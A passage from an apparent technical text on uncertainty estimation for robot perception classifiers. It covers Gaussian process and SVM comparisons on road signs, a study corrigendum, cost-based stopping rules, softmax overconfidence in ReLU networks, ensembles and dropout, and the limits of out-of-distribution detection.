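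The first formula has a close counterpart in an SVM, whose score is also a weighted sum of kernel values. An SVM has no equivalent of the second formula, which moderates the probability in step 4.

The drawback is that it takes a lot of computation. K has a row and a column for every training example, and Bortolussi notes that the work of inverting such a matrix grows with the cube of the number of examples. The informative vector machine (IVM) reduces the work by keeping only a subset of the training examples. It builds the subset one example at a time, always adding the one that most reduces the entropy of the distribution over scores. Grimmett and colleagues set it to keep 40 per cent of the training examples.

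### What the kernel counts as far away

The kernel alone decides whether x* is similar to the training data. A common non-linear choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d²/2l²)

where d is the distance between the two inputs, l is the length scale and s² is the variance before training. Suppose that there is just one training example, labelled "clear", and that s² is 25. By the Laplace formulas and MacKay's approximation, the probability of "clear" is 0.75 at the example itself, 0.62 at a distance of one length scale and 0.50 at three. Far from the data, then, the classifier returns to complete uncertainty, which is the behaviour that Grimmett and colleagues want.

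But this depends on the length scale. If l is 1, an input at distance 3 gets a probability of 0.50. If l is 10, the same input gets 0.73, nearly as high as at the training example, because it is only 0.3 length scales away. The training algorithm usually sets l by maximising p(Y | X), the probability of the training labels given the inputs. It therefore picks a length scale that suits the classes in the training set, without using any information about other classes.

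With a linear kernel, the probability need not return to 0.5. In the two-feature example, suppose that training also leaves a little doubt about w₁, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Nearly every boundary then gives a very large positive score to an image whose first feature is 1,000 and whose second is 0. The averaged probability of "clear" is about 0.999, the share of boundaries with a positive w₁, even though the image is a thousand times further out than any training image. Averaging adds uncertainty only where the plausible models make different predictions, and restricting them to straight boundaries limits how much their predictions can differ in that direction.

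Distance also depends on how the software turns images into features. For road signs and traffic lights, the Oxford group compared each image with 200 small template patches and recorded how well each patch matched. Two images that match the templates equally badly are close together under this description, whatever they show. Grimmett and colleagues ask how anyone can guarantee that unseen classes will lie far from the training data, and answer, "In truth, we cannot." They also question whether distance under a kernel is a sensible basis for uncertainty.

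### Seven classifiers and five unfamiliar road signs

The 2016 study compared seven off-the-shelf classifiers: three Gaussian process classifiers (one with a linear kernel, one with a squared exponential kernel, and the IVM), a linear SVM, a non-linear SVM, LogitBoost, and a random forest. The forest had 500 decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data and features, and its probability for a class was the share of trees that chose that class. It therefore also averages over many boundaries, but weights them equally.

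Grimmett and colleagues trained each of the seven classifiers to tell stop signs from "lorries prohibited" signs, using 200 German photographs of each sign, and tested it on another 400. All seven scored 1.000 on precision, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), and all were confident in their answers. Confidence on familiar signs matters because a classifier that always returned 0.5 would have a normalised entropy of 1 on unfamiliar signs and still be useless.

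The researchers then showed the classifiers five kinds of sign missing from the training set: roadworks ahead, keep left, yield, right ahead and the 70 km/h limit. The classifiers could only answer "stop" or "lorries prohibited", so every answer was wrong. The researchers repeated the experiment 40 times for each sign, with new samples of images and templates. The table gives the mean normalised entropy for one of the five signs, followed by the lowest and highest means across all five.

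| Classifier | One unseen sign | Lowest of the five | Highest of the five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informative vector machine | 0.776 | 0.539 | 0.931 |
| Non-linear Gaussian process | 0.751 | 0.546 | 0.934 |
| Linear Gaussian process | 0.776 | 0.569 | 0.925 |
| Random forest | 0.756 | 0.394 | 0.904 |
| Non-linear SVM | 0.476 | 0.407 | 0.641 |
| Linear SVM | 0.664 | 0.177 | 0.705 |
| LogitBoost | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.059 |

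LogitBoost assigned a probability close to 1 to its wrong answers every time. An entropy of 0.019 corresponds to a probability of about 0.998. The three Gaussian process classifiers were more uncertain than both SVMs on every sign, but not always by much. On the sign that gave the IVM its lowest mean, the non-linear SVM's mean was 0.407, which is lower by 0.13, less than the combined standard error. The random forest was slightly less uncertain than the non-linear SVM on that sign.

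Even the better figures are not very reassuring, since an entropy of 0.539 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 for one of two wrong answers. In a separate run, the speed-limit sign produced the least uncertainty, which Grimmett and colleagues attribute to its resemblance to "lorries prohibited", as both signs are round with a red border. If the features and kernel place the two signs close together, averaging can't do much to raise the uncertainty.

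The 2013 paper reported a similar experiment with five classifiers and ten repetitions, but its results were less consistent. The non-linear Gaussian process was again more uncertain than the non-linear SVM on all five unseen signs, but on one of them the difference was only 0.259 to 0.255. The linear Gaussian process was less uncertain than the non-linear SVM on three of the five signs. So averaging didn't reliably affect uncertainty more than the choice of kernel did.

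The non-linear SVM's behaviour in that experiment fits the explanation given earlier. Its mean entropy stayed between 0.255 and 0.335 for all five signs, and its outputs for "roadworks ahead" clustered tightly around a single value. We would expect this if most of the unfamiliar signs were so far from the training data that the score had settled near its constant. Grimmett and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the probabilities change only gradually far from the boundary.

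### Traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

Robots more often need to distinguish one kind of object from everything else in the background. For traffic lights, the 2016 study used street images from central Paris, with a test set of 1,000 traffic lights and 2,500 background patches. For pedestrians, it used the Daimler collection, with a test set of 8,000 pedestrians and 16,000 background patches. For cars, it used KITTI, which was recorded from a car in a German city, with a test set of 2,000 cars and 5,000 background patches. The features for pedestrians and cars described the directions of edges in the image instead of matches to templates.

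Most of the classifiers again performed similarly on the standard measures. F1 ranged from 0.938 to 0.956 on traffic lights. On pedestrians, both non-linear classifiers and the IVM scored between 0.911 and 0.913, and on cars all three scored 0.790. The random forest did worse on the harder tasks, detecting only 60 per cent of the pedestrians and 55 per cent of the cars.

To compare confidence, the researchers counted the right and wrong answers each classifier gave below a given level of normalised entropy. The SVMs and LogitBoost generally gave more correct answers at low entropy, but they also made more of their mistakes there. The Gaussian process classifiers made most of their mistakes at high entropy, but they were also less certain of many correct answers. A robot that refuses to act on uncertain answers would therefore make fewer confident errors with a Gaussian process classifier,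 but it would need to look again or ask someone more often.

The random forest was uncertain about nearly everything. Grimmett and colleagues allow that it might be introspective in a sense, but it is less useful than a classifier that is uncertain when it is wrong and confident when it is right. They found that all seven classifiers fell short of both aims to some degree.

They also found that when the IVM kept a larger share of its training examples, it became more confident about both its correct answers and its mistakes. They suggest that more data might therefore improve the classifier by making it more confident when it is right. For an unfamiliar object, though, more data could make things worse.

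The behaviour of a perfectly introspective classifier is hard to define. Grimmett and colleagues suggest that its answers with an uncertainty of 0.9 should be wrong one time in ten. This can't be right if uncertainty means normalised entropy, because an entropy of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.68 for the favoured class, so a classifier with accurate probabilities would be wrong about 32 per cent of the time. They may have meant a confidence of 0.9, in which case they are describing calibration, the requirement that stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

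### Acting when the two mistakes have different costs

Uncertainty matters to a robot through the actions it leads to. The stopping rule used earlier fixed the cost of a needless stop at 1. In its general form, a needless stop (a false positive) costs C_FP and driving into an obstacle (a false negative) costs C_FN. Going is then cheaper than stopping if C_FN × p < C_FP × (1 − p), where p is the probability of an obstacle, so the vehicle should go only if

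p < C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Averaging can change what the vehicle does under this rule. If a collision is three times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should stop when the probability of an obstacle is above 0.25. In the two-feature example, the single boundary gives the strange image a 5 per cent probability of being an obstacle, so the vehicle drives on. Averaging raises that probability to 29 per cent, so the vehicle stops.

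Grimmett and colleagues recommend that engineers enter the true costs and let the rule choose the action, rather than adjust the costs until the robot behaves as they would like. The true costs are usually easier to work out than a probability threshold. Raising C_FN also cannot fix a badly overconfident classifier. If the classifier gives a pedestrian a probability of one in a million, the vehicle will keep going until the cost ratio reaches about a million, and at much lower ratios it will already be stopping for almost everything else.

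The 2016 study tested the rule by keeping the penalty for a needless stop at 1 and raising the penalty for a missed object from 1 to 10 million. At the top of that range, the vehicle should go only if the probability of an object is below one in ten million. The study's test sets were too small to check such a probability. It would take about 30 million images rated below that threshold, none containing an object, to show with 95 per cent confidence that such images contain one less than once in ten million cases. The largest of the three test sets had 16,000 background images. Even if a classifier rated all of these below the threshold and every pedestrian above it, the result would show only that the error rate was below about one in 5,300.

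A single mistake can also dominate the total cost. In the traffic-light test, a vehicle that stops for every background patch incurs a cost of 2,500. If the cost of missing a light is set at one million, one miss adds 400 times as much as all those needless stops together. At such high settings, the cost curves mostly depend on whether one or two images out of thousands happened to fall below a tiny threshold.

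### The corrigendum

The original version of the 2016 paper concluded that classifiers that average over models make better decisions than those with a single boundary, and so would cause fewer catastrophic accidents. The SVMs' losses rose steeply as the penalty for missing an object increased, which seemed to support this. The researchers later found that part of the rise came from a fault in how they had calibrated the SVMs.

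The limits set on the search for A and B in Platt's formula meant that the SVMs never returned a probability between 0.0025 and some value below one in a million. Some inputs that belonged in this gap were given probabilities below it. Suppose that a pedestrian should have received a probability of 0.002. The vehicle should then stop once a collision costs about 500 times as much as a needless stop. With the probability pushed below one in a million, it would keep going until the ratio passed a million, and the recorded cost of the miss would grow with the ratio until then. The gap also explains why the number of correct SVM decisions stayed flat between ratios of about 400 and a million, since no SVM outputs lay in the range the threshold was crossing.

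Grimmett and colleagues fixed the fault, repeated the experiment and published the results in a corrigendum. The SVMs improved, especially the non-linear one. On traffic lights, the linear SVM still had higher costs than every classifier except LogitBoost. On pedestrians, both SVMs still made bad decisions, though less catastrophic ones than before. On cars, the linear SVM did as badly as before, and the extra runs also revealed catastrophic decisions by the linear Gaussian process, which averages over many models.

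Grimmett and colleagues revised their conclusion to say that the differences in introspection were too small to affect decisions consistently. No real classifier in the study was introspective enough to avoid catastrophic decisions on all three datasets. The random forest avoided heavily penalized errors, but only by being uncertain about every decision, so a vehicle using it would hardly move once the penalty for collisions became high. The paper's abstract on the Technical University of Munich's listing still contains the original claim that better introspection improves decisions.

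The corrigendum also introduces two imaginary classifiers, each wrong 25 per cent of the time on a balanced test. The "uniform" classifier is equally likely to be wrong at every level of confidence. The "optimal" one makes mistakes only when its probability is close to 0.5. In simulation, the optimal classifier never had higher total costs than the uniform one at any cost ratio. Grimmett and colleagues therefore maintain that introspection is crucial for decisions, even though the real classifiers weren't introspective enough.

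The simulation supports the original argument, but it also shows that the real tests could reveal little at extreme cost ratios. Each run had 2,000 objects. If the uniform classifier's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 500 of those objects get a probability below 0.5, and on average 1,000 × t of them fall below any smaller threshold t. At a cost ratio of 100,000, that is 0.01 objects per run, so all ten runs together would have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing a catastrophic miss. A classifier with no introspection would usually pass the test at that ratio because the test was too short.

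### What remains of the case for averaging

The results on unfamiliar road signs still hold after the correction. The fault affected only probabilities below 0.0025 (or above 0.9975, if the classes are swapped), where normalised entropy is at most about 0.025. It could not have changed the entropy of any one answer by more than that, which is far too little to explain a gap such as the one between 0.776 and 0.476.

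The detection tests also still show a difference in where the errors fall. On all three datasets, the classifiers that average had a larger share of their mistakes within a given distance of 0.5 than the SVMs and LogitBoost did. The single-boundary classifiers looked overconfident even compared with the hypothetical uniform one. But the corrigendum describes the Gaussian process classifiers as only "slightly more introspective" than the SVMs, and it acknowledges that the choice of kernel and calibration method may have influenced the results.

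Calibration probably explains part of LogitBoost's poor results. The SVMs used Platt's curve, fitted to held-out images, whereas LogitBoost used fixed constants. Blair, Thompson and Robertson (2014), in *Introspective Classification for Pedestrian Detection*, measured the effect of calibration on AdaBoost, a close relative of LogitBoost. They scored each detector by twice the squared difference between its probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. AdaBoost scored 0.797 with fixed constants and 0.331 with Platt's method. A non-linear Gaussian process classifier scored 0.595 and a linear one 0.978.

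The non-linear Gaussian process also produced 1,030 false positives, against 93 for AdaBoost with Platt's method, and took 142 seconds, against 0.058. Blair and colleagues warn that the times aren't directly comparable, because some programs were in C++ and others in MATLAB. They found that both methods improved on fixed constants. So for ordinary pedestrian images, a two-number correction to a fast classifier could do at least as well as averaging over models.

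Platt's method can't do the same for unfamiliar images, because it uses only the score and so gives any two inputs with the same score the same probability. In the two-feature example, the strange image and an ordinary clear path both score 3 under the single boundary, so they get the same probability whatever the values of A and B. The SVMs in the road-sign experiment used Platt's method and were still less uncertain than the Gaussian process classifiers about every unseen sign. Platt's method corrects confidence that is wrong on average over familiar data, while averaging over models can, with a suitable kernel, also take into account how unfamiliar an input is.

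Single-boundary classifiers can still sometimes pick out new objects. In *Identifying Anomalous Objects in SAS Imagery Using Uncertainty*, Blair, Thompson and Robertson trained detectors to find cones and wedges in sonar images of the seabed. They then used high normalised entropy (above 0.9) to look for cylinders, which the detectors had never seen. On one set of images, a non-linear SVM flagged 12 of the 27 cylinders with 17 false alarms. A linear SVM flagged 24, but with 2,804 false alarms, many more than an operator could reasonably check.

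Blair and colleagues left out a non-linear Gaussian process, which might have been expected to do better, because it could not tell the trained classes apart. The detectors they evaluated for cones and wedges, including a linear Gaussian process, were all significantly overconfident. Ripples on the seabed, which were common in the test images but absent from the training images, caused most of the problems. When the ripples were the right size, the detectors mistook their highlights and shadows for objects. The linear Gaussian process should have become uncertain far from its training data, but it was overconfident on this real change of seabed, perhaps because its kernel didn't place the ripples far from the training images. Neither group tested deep networks, which Grimmett and colleagues left for later work.

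## Uncertainty estimates in deep networks under distribution shift

Grimmett and colleagues compared classifiers that used features designed by engineers, such as template matches and edge directions. Most robots now use deep networks for perception, which learn their own features by passing each image through many layers of simple operations. Learned features make a classifier more accurate, but they don't by themselves make it uncertain about unfamiliar images.

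### Why a softmax output can approach certainty

The last layer of a network gives each class k a score f_k, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σᵣ e^(f_r)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, and a difference of 8 gives it 0.9997.

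Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that these gaps grow without limit as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. Their proof covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type. Such a unit outputs max(0, t), so it either passes its input t on unchanged or outputs zero. The argument has three steps:

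1. For any fixed pattern of active units, the network only multiplies and adds. It therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region the logits are a linear function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α. The points αx move outwards along a straight line, and a straight line can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it. Since the number of regions is finite, the line eventually stays in one of them.
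3. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and r is α(v_k − v_r)·x + (a_k − a_r), where v_k is the row of V for class k. Unless two rows are identical or x happens to produce a tie, the leading class pulls ahead in proportion to α and its probability approaches 1.

If the gap is 0.4α, the leading class has a probability of 0.60 at α = 1, 0.98 at α = 10 and 0.9997 at α = 20. Engineers often correct overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T fitted to held-out images, but this only moves the overconfidence to larger α. With T = 2, the network reaches the same probabilities at twice the distance.

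Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to camera images. Hein and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9 per cent confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they then forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95 per cent confident on 99.9 per cent of the images.

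The network was also confident about real photographs that belonged to none of its classes. Its average confidence was 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, compared with 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images. A threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the last layer and proves that confidence can then no longer grow arbitrarily high far from the training data. In ReLU networks, the extra class dominates the original ones in that region.

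### Dropout and ensembles

Averaging over models, the approach behind Gaussian process classifiers, requires several networks that fit the same training data. Dropout produces them from a single training run. During training, it switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them. Engineers normally disable dropout after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, runs each image through the network k times with different units switched off, and averages the k softmax outputs. The entropy of that average is the uncertainty score.

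A deep ensemble consists of k networks, each trained separately on the whole training set from different random starting weights. The robot averages their outputs.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) reports that an ensemble of k networks and dropout with k passes both multiply the computation per image by k. The ensemble also takes k times the storage, while dropout needs only one set of parameters. If a camera delivers ten images a second and one pass takes 20 milliseconds, five passes run one after another take up all the time between images. Applying dropout only just before the last layer takes much less computation, because the robot computes the earlier layers once per image.

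Suppose an ensemble of five networks classifies images as "pedestrian", "vehicle" or "clear". The entropy of the averaged output is again the sum of the networks' average entropy and the disagreement between them. The table shows the normalised values for three invented images. Where it gives only some of a network's probabilities, the other classes share the remainder equally.

| Image | Outputs of the five networks | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
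| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rider on a new kind of scooter | Two give "pedestrian" 0.9, two give "vehicle" 0.9, one gives "clear" 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| A grey shape at dusk | All give "pedestrian" 0.50 and "vehicle" 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
| A low trailer the colour of the road | All give "clear" 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

For the scooter, the averaged probabilities are 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, which is close to complete uncertainty even though each network gives one class a fairly high probability. A threshold of 0.5 on total entropy flags both the scooter and the grey shape, while the same threshold on disagreement flags only the scooter. Neither flags the trailer. Networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake, and averaging their outputs then does not correct it.

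Disagreement can still be a useful warning on a vehicle. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated self-driving car in which mutual information (the disagreement term) was a promising indicator of an approaching crash.

### Scores based on distance

Some networks become uncertain far from their training data by design. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms e^(−γd²), where d is the distance from the input to one training example and γ sets how quickly the term fades. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

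r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A measures how much the weights differ between classes. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.05, an input more than about 2.2 units from every training example gets probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55.

However, the distance between raw images is a poor measure of how much their content differs, since moving a pedestrian a few pixels can change thousands of pixel values. A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) measures distance between learned features instead. It limits how strongly each layer can stretch or squeeze its input, so clearly different images keep clearly different features. An approximate Gaussian process replaces the ordinary last layer, and its variance rises with distance from the training features, which moves the probabilities towards 1/K. The robot needs only one pass per image and a small extra calculation, but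 engineers have to train the network with these constraints.

Constraining the earlier layers may be essential. Ovadia and colleagues put a Gaussian process on top of an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, and it did no better than last-layer dropout. If the earlier layers give an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, the last layer can't separate them.

The Mahalanobis distance works with a network that engineers have already trained. They record the features e(x) of every training image just before the last layer, then calculate the mean μ_c for each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The score for a new image is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

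s(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The covariance matrix gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. Suppose that two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. If an image lies 0.5 from the class mean on both, the first feature adds 0.25 to the score and the second adds 25. The robot again needs only one forward pass. For a network with 2,048 features, it must also store a matrix of about 4.2 million numbers, which is small compared with the network itself.

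### How the estimates held up under distortion

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested several of these methods on distorted test images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, including blur, at five levels of intensity. The distortions did not change the correct labels, so this was covariate shift.

Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. To calculate it, the network's answers are sorted into buckets by confidence, and the gap in each bucket is the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. For example, a bucket of 100 images with an average confidence of 90 per cent and 70 correct answers has a gap of 0.20. The table gives the median calibration error across the distorted test sets and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

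| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted images but much less well on severely distorted ones, because it fits T to images from the training distribution. On online ad-click data with some inputs scrambled, its probabilities were slightly worse than the uncorrected ones.

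The ensemble was the most robust to severe distortion. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no such gain, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come simply from having more parameters. Most of the improvement came from the first five members. The dropout results used 128 passes per image, far more than most robots could run, but the gains were also small beyond about five passes. Last-layer dropout, which takes less computation, did slightly worse than the plain network on CIFAR-10, with a median gap of 0.136, but better on ImageNet.

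Even the ensemble's gap of 0.053 is large compared with the vehicle's stopping threshold of 0.01. The planner needs accurate probabilities near zero, and a network whose confidence is typically off by five percentage points may not provide them.

The methods handled new classes worse than distorted inputs. In one experiment, networks trained to recognise DNA from ten classes of bacteria were also tested on sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 per cent of the answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were correct.

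### Dropout in an object detector

A robot usually has to find several objects in one image, which makes averaging predictions harder. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to apply Monte Carlo dropout to object detection. "Open-set" means that the robot may meet classes missing from the training data. The paper's detector, SSD, draws boxes around objects and gives each box a softmax output. With dropout on, the boxes move slightly from pass to pass, so the software has to group the boxes that belong to the same object before averaging their outputs.

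Miller and colleagues grouped boxes whose shared area was at least 95 per cent of their combined area. For one example image, a single pass produced 9 boxes and 42 passes produced 393, which formed 29 groups. The software averaged the outputs within each group and rejected the group if the entropy was too high.

"Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions" tests an object detector that uses dropout to estimate how uncertain its labels are. It uses 30,000 computer-generated images of indoor scenes, which contain 182 kinds of object, 100 of them unknown to the detector. It also uses images a robot recorded in nine places on a university campus, including a supermarket and a car park. The paper reports that dropout raised recall by 12.3 per cent at the same precision as the standard detector, or precision by 15.1 per cent at the same recall.

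At the settings with the best balance of precision and recall, dropout mostly helped the detector find known objects in the generated scenes. Using 42 passes raised recall from 0.165 to 0.278 and precision from 0.328 to 0.347, but the number of times the detector labelled an unknown object as a known one also rose, from 18,331 to 32,034. The ordinary detector with an entropy threshold on a single pass made the fewest such errors, 12,638, though its recall was only 0.160.

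The strict overlap rule explains part of the increase, because it often leaves several groups for one object, each counted as a separate error. *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (2018) points out that the first studies in this area had not examined how the grouping method affects the results. An ensemble of detectors has the same difficulty.

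### Large pretrained networks

Networks and their training sets have grown enormously since then. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested whether this growth has solved the problem. They used 14 networks, with ImageNet as the familiar data and several collections of other images as the unfamiliar data. Their scores included the highest softmax probability, the entropy and two other quantities calculated from the logits. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of familiar images, these scores missed more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones on average.

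Another common measure, AUROC, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Li and colleagues used it to measure how much information the features contain about whether an image is unfamiliar. They trained a simple linear classifier, which they call the Oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector could be trained this way, because nobody has the unfamiliar images in advance.

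The Oracle sets a rough ceiling on performance. Even with the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale image data, it fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet. The Oracle is linear and uses only the features just before the last layer, so a more flexible detector, or one that also used earlier layers, might find differences that it missed. Li and colleagues' description of the shortfall as irreducible is therefore too strong for detectors in general.

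The Mahalanobis distance illustrates why the best practical score did worse than the Oracle. Many features vary for reasons unrelated to whether an image is unfamiliar, which adds noise to the distance. Using the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful feature directions raised its AUROC by an average of more than ten percentage points across four ImageNet networks. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for images of textures and of plants and animals, so an engineer who doesn't know what the robot will encounter can't tell which directions to keep.

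Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. Bigger networks learn more features, and some of these happen to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. But on difficult comparisons such as ImageNet-OOD, they found that the number of such features grows extremely slowly with network size.

### Whether the scores answer the right question

Entropy measures how uncertain a classifier is among its own classes, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an image's features are. Li and colleagues' main objection is that neither is the probability that an image comes from a different distribution, and they argue that no better scoring formula can fix this.

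Their simplest example is a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

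Uncertainty scores can also flag images from the training distribution as out-of-distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network trained on ImageNet should be uncertain about their labels. These scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues argue that ensembles and other methods of measuring epistemic uncertainty also fail to measure how unfamiliar an input is. As the training set grows, the plausible networks become more alike, and their disagreement shrinks towards zero even on inputs that are still unfamiliar. They demonstrated this with a network whose last layer averaged over many possible weights. With more training data, its detection got worse and approached the performance of a single network.

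This argument assumes that enough training data will determine every parameter, which is not always true. In the earlier two-feature example, the second feature was zero in every training image, so adding more such images would never reduce the uncertainty about its weight. The argument is stronger for real networks if their training features vary at least a little in every direction, because enough data will then determine all the weights of a last layer.

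Training on unfamiliar examples has drawbacks. In outlier exposure, engineers train the network to give every class the same probability on a set of unrelated images. Li and colleagues found that this improved the detection of new classes on most benchmarks, but accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images fell by more than 10 per cent. A robot with such a network might detect more strange objects but recognise fewer pedestrians in bad weather. Adding an "anything else" class also had limited success. One network was trained on the classes "keyboard" and "porcupine", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It later put bottles and cans into the extra class, but not hamsters or mice.

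Modelling the training distribution directly isn't enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, because by Bayes' rule the chance that an input x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar). Li and colleagues take familiar inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same probability density, so a threshold on that density flags both or neither. But the ratio is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2, so only 2 is likely to be unfamiliar. Calculating the ratio requires a distribution for inputs that nobody has yet seen.

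A defender of these scores can reply that a robot doesn't need the ratio. On the competence view described by Sinha and colleagues, it doesn't matter where an input comes from, only whether the network can handle it correctly. An alarm is then appropriate for a crowded ImageNet photograph that leaves the network uncertain, since its answer may well be wrong, but unnecessary for a night-time pedestrian it recognises easily.

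That reply deals well with ambiguous images and with covariate shift. It doesn't rescue the network that confidently labels a dog as a cat, because the answer is wrong and the score gives no warning. (Monitoring a robot for failure instead of novelty raises further questions, which a later section takes up.)

### Limits on learning to detect the unknown

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm trained only on familiar data can be guaranteed to detect unfamiliar data. In their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they call detection learnable if an algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the training set grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

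No method can learn the best rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs from training data for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, because some pairs overlap. Suppose that familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unfamiliar ones between 0.5 and 1.5, so that inputs between 0.5 and 1 could be either. If a tenth of the robot's inputs are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts this middle range and misclassifies 5 per cent of inputs. If nine-tenths are unfamiliar, the best rule flags the range, again with 5 per cent errors, and accepting it would raise the error rate to 45 per cent. The training data are the same in both cases and contain no information about how often unfamiliar inputs will occur.

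Detection can be difficult even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap. Two camera images almost never match exactly, so a detector that flags everything outside its training set would flag nearly every new image of a familiar scene. It has to accept images that are close to the training examples, but some unfamiliar images may be closer still. Fang and colleagues prove that with standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are 256^10,000 possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, so meeting it is of little practical help.

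The theorems require a detector to succeed on every unfamiliar distribution, including ones designed to fit into the gaps between training examples. Real distributions may be easier. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) confirm that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and any type of detector is allowed. But they prove that it becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some fixed distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

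This detector's false-alarm rate is the missing mass that Maurer defined by distance, with τ in place of r. It can fall very slowly as examples are added when the inputs have many features. Dividing each feature's range into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two features and ten billion for ten, and a detector with a small τ might need an example in nearly every cell. The result also assumes that engineers know τ and have a distance measure that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The learned features provided no such measure for the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' experiment.

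Fang and colleagues show that out-of-distribution detection is learnable for images whose subjects and style both differ clearly from the training data, but they warn against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Near and far inputs

Researchers call an unfamiliar input "near" if it resembles the training data in some way and "far" if it is clearly different. This distinction explains much of the difference between good and poor benchmark scores.

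Hein and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which worked for inputs that look nothing like CIFAR-10 but not for similar images. Noise made up half of each training batch, and they penalised high confidence both on the noise and on the nearby variations of it that gave the highest confidence they could find. Average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers. The test error on CIFAR-10 didn't rise. But confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs from other classes.

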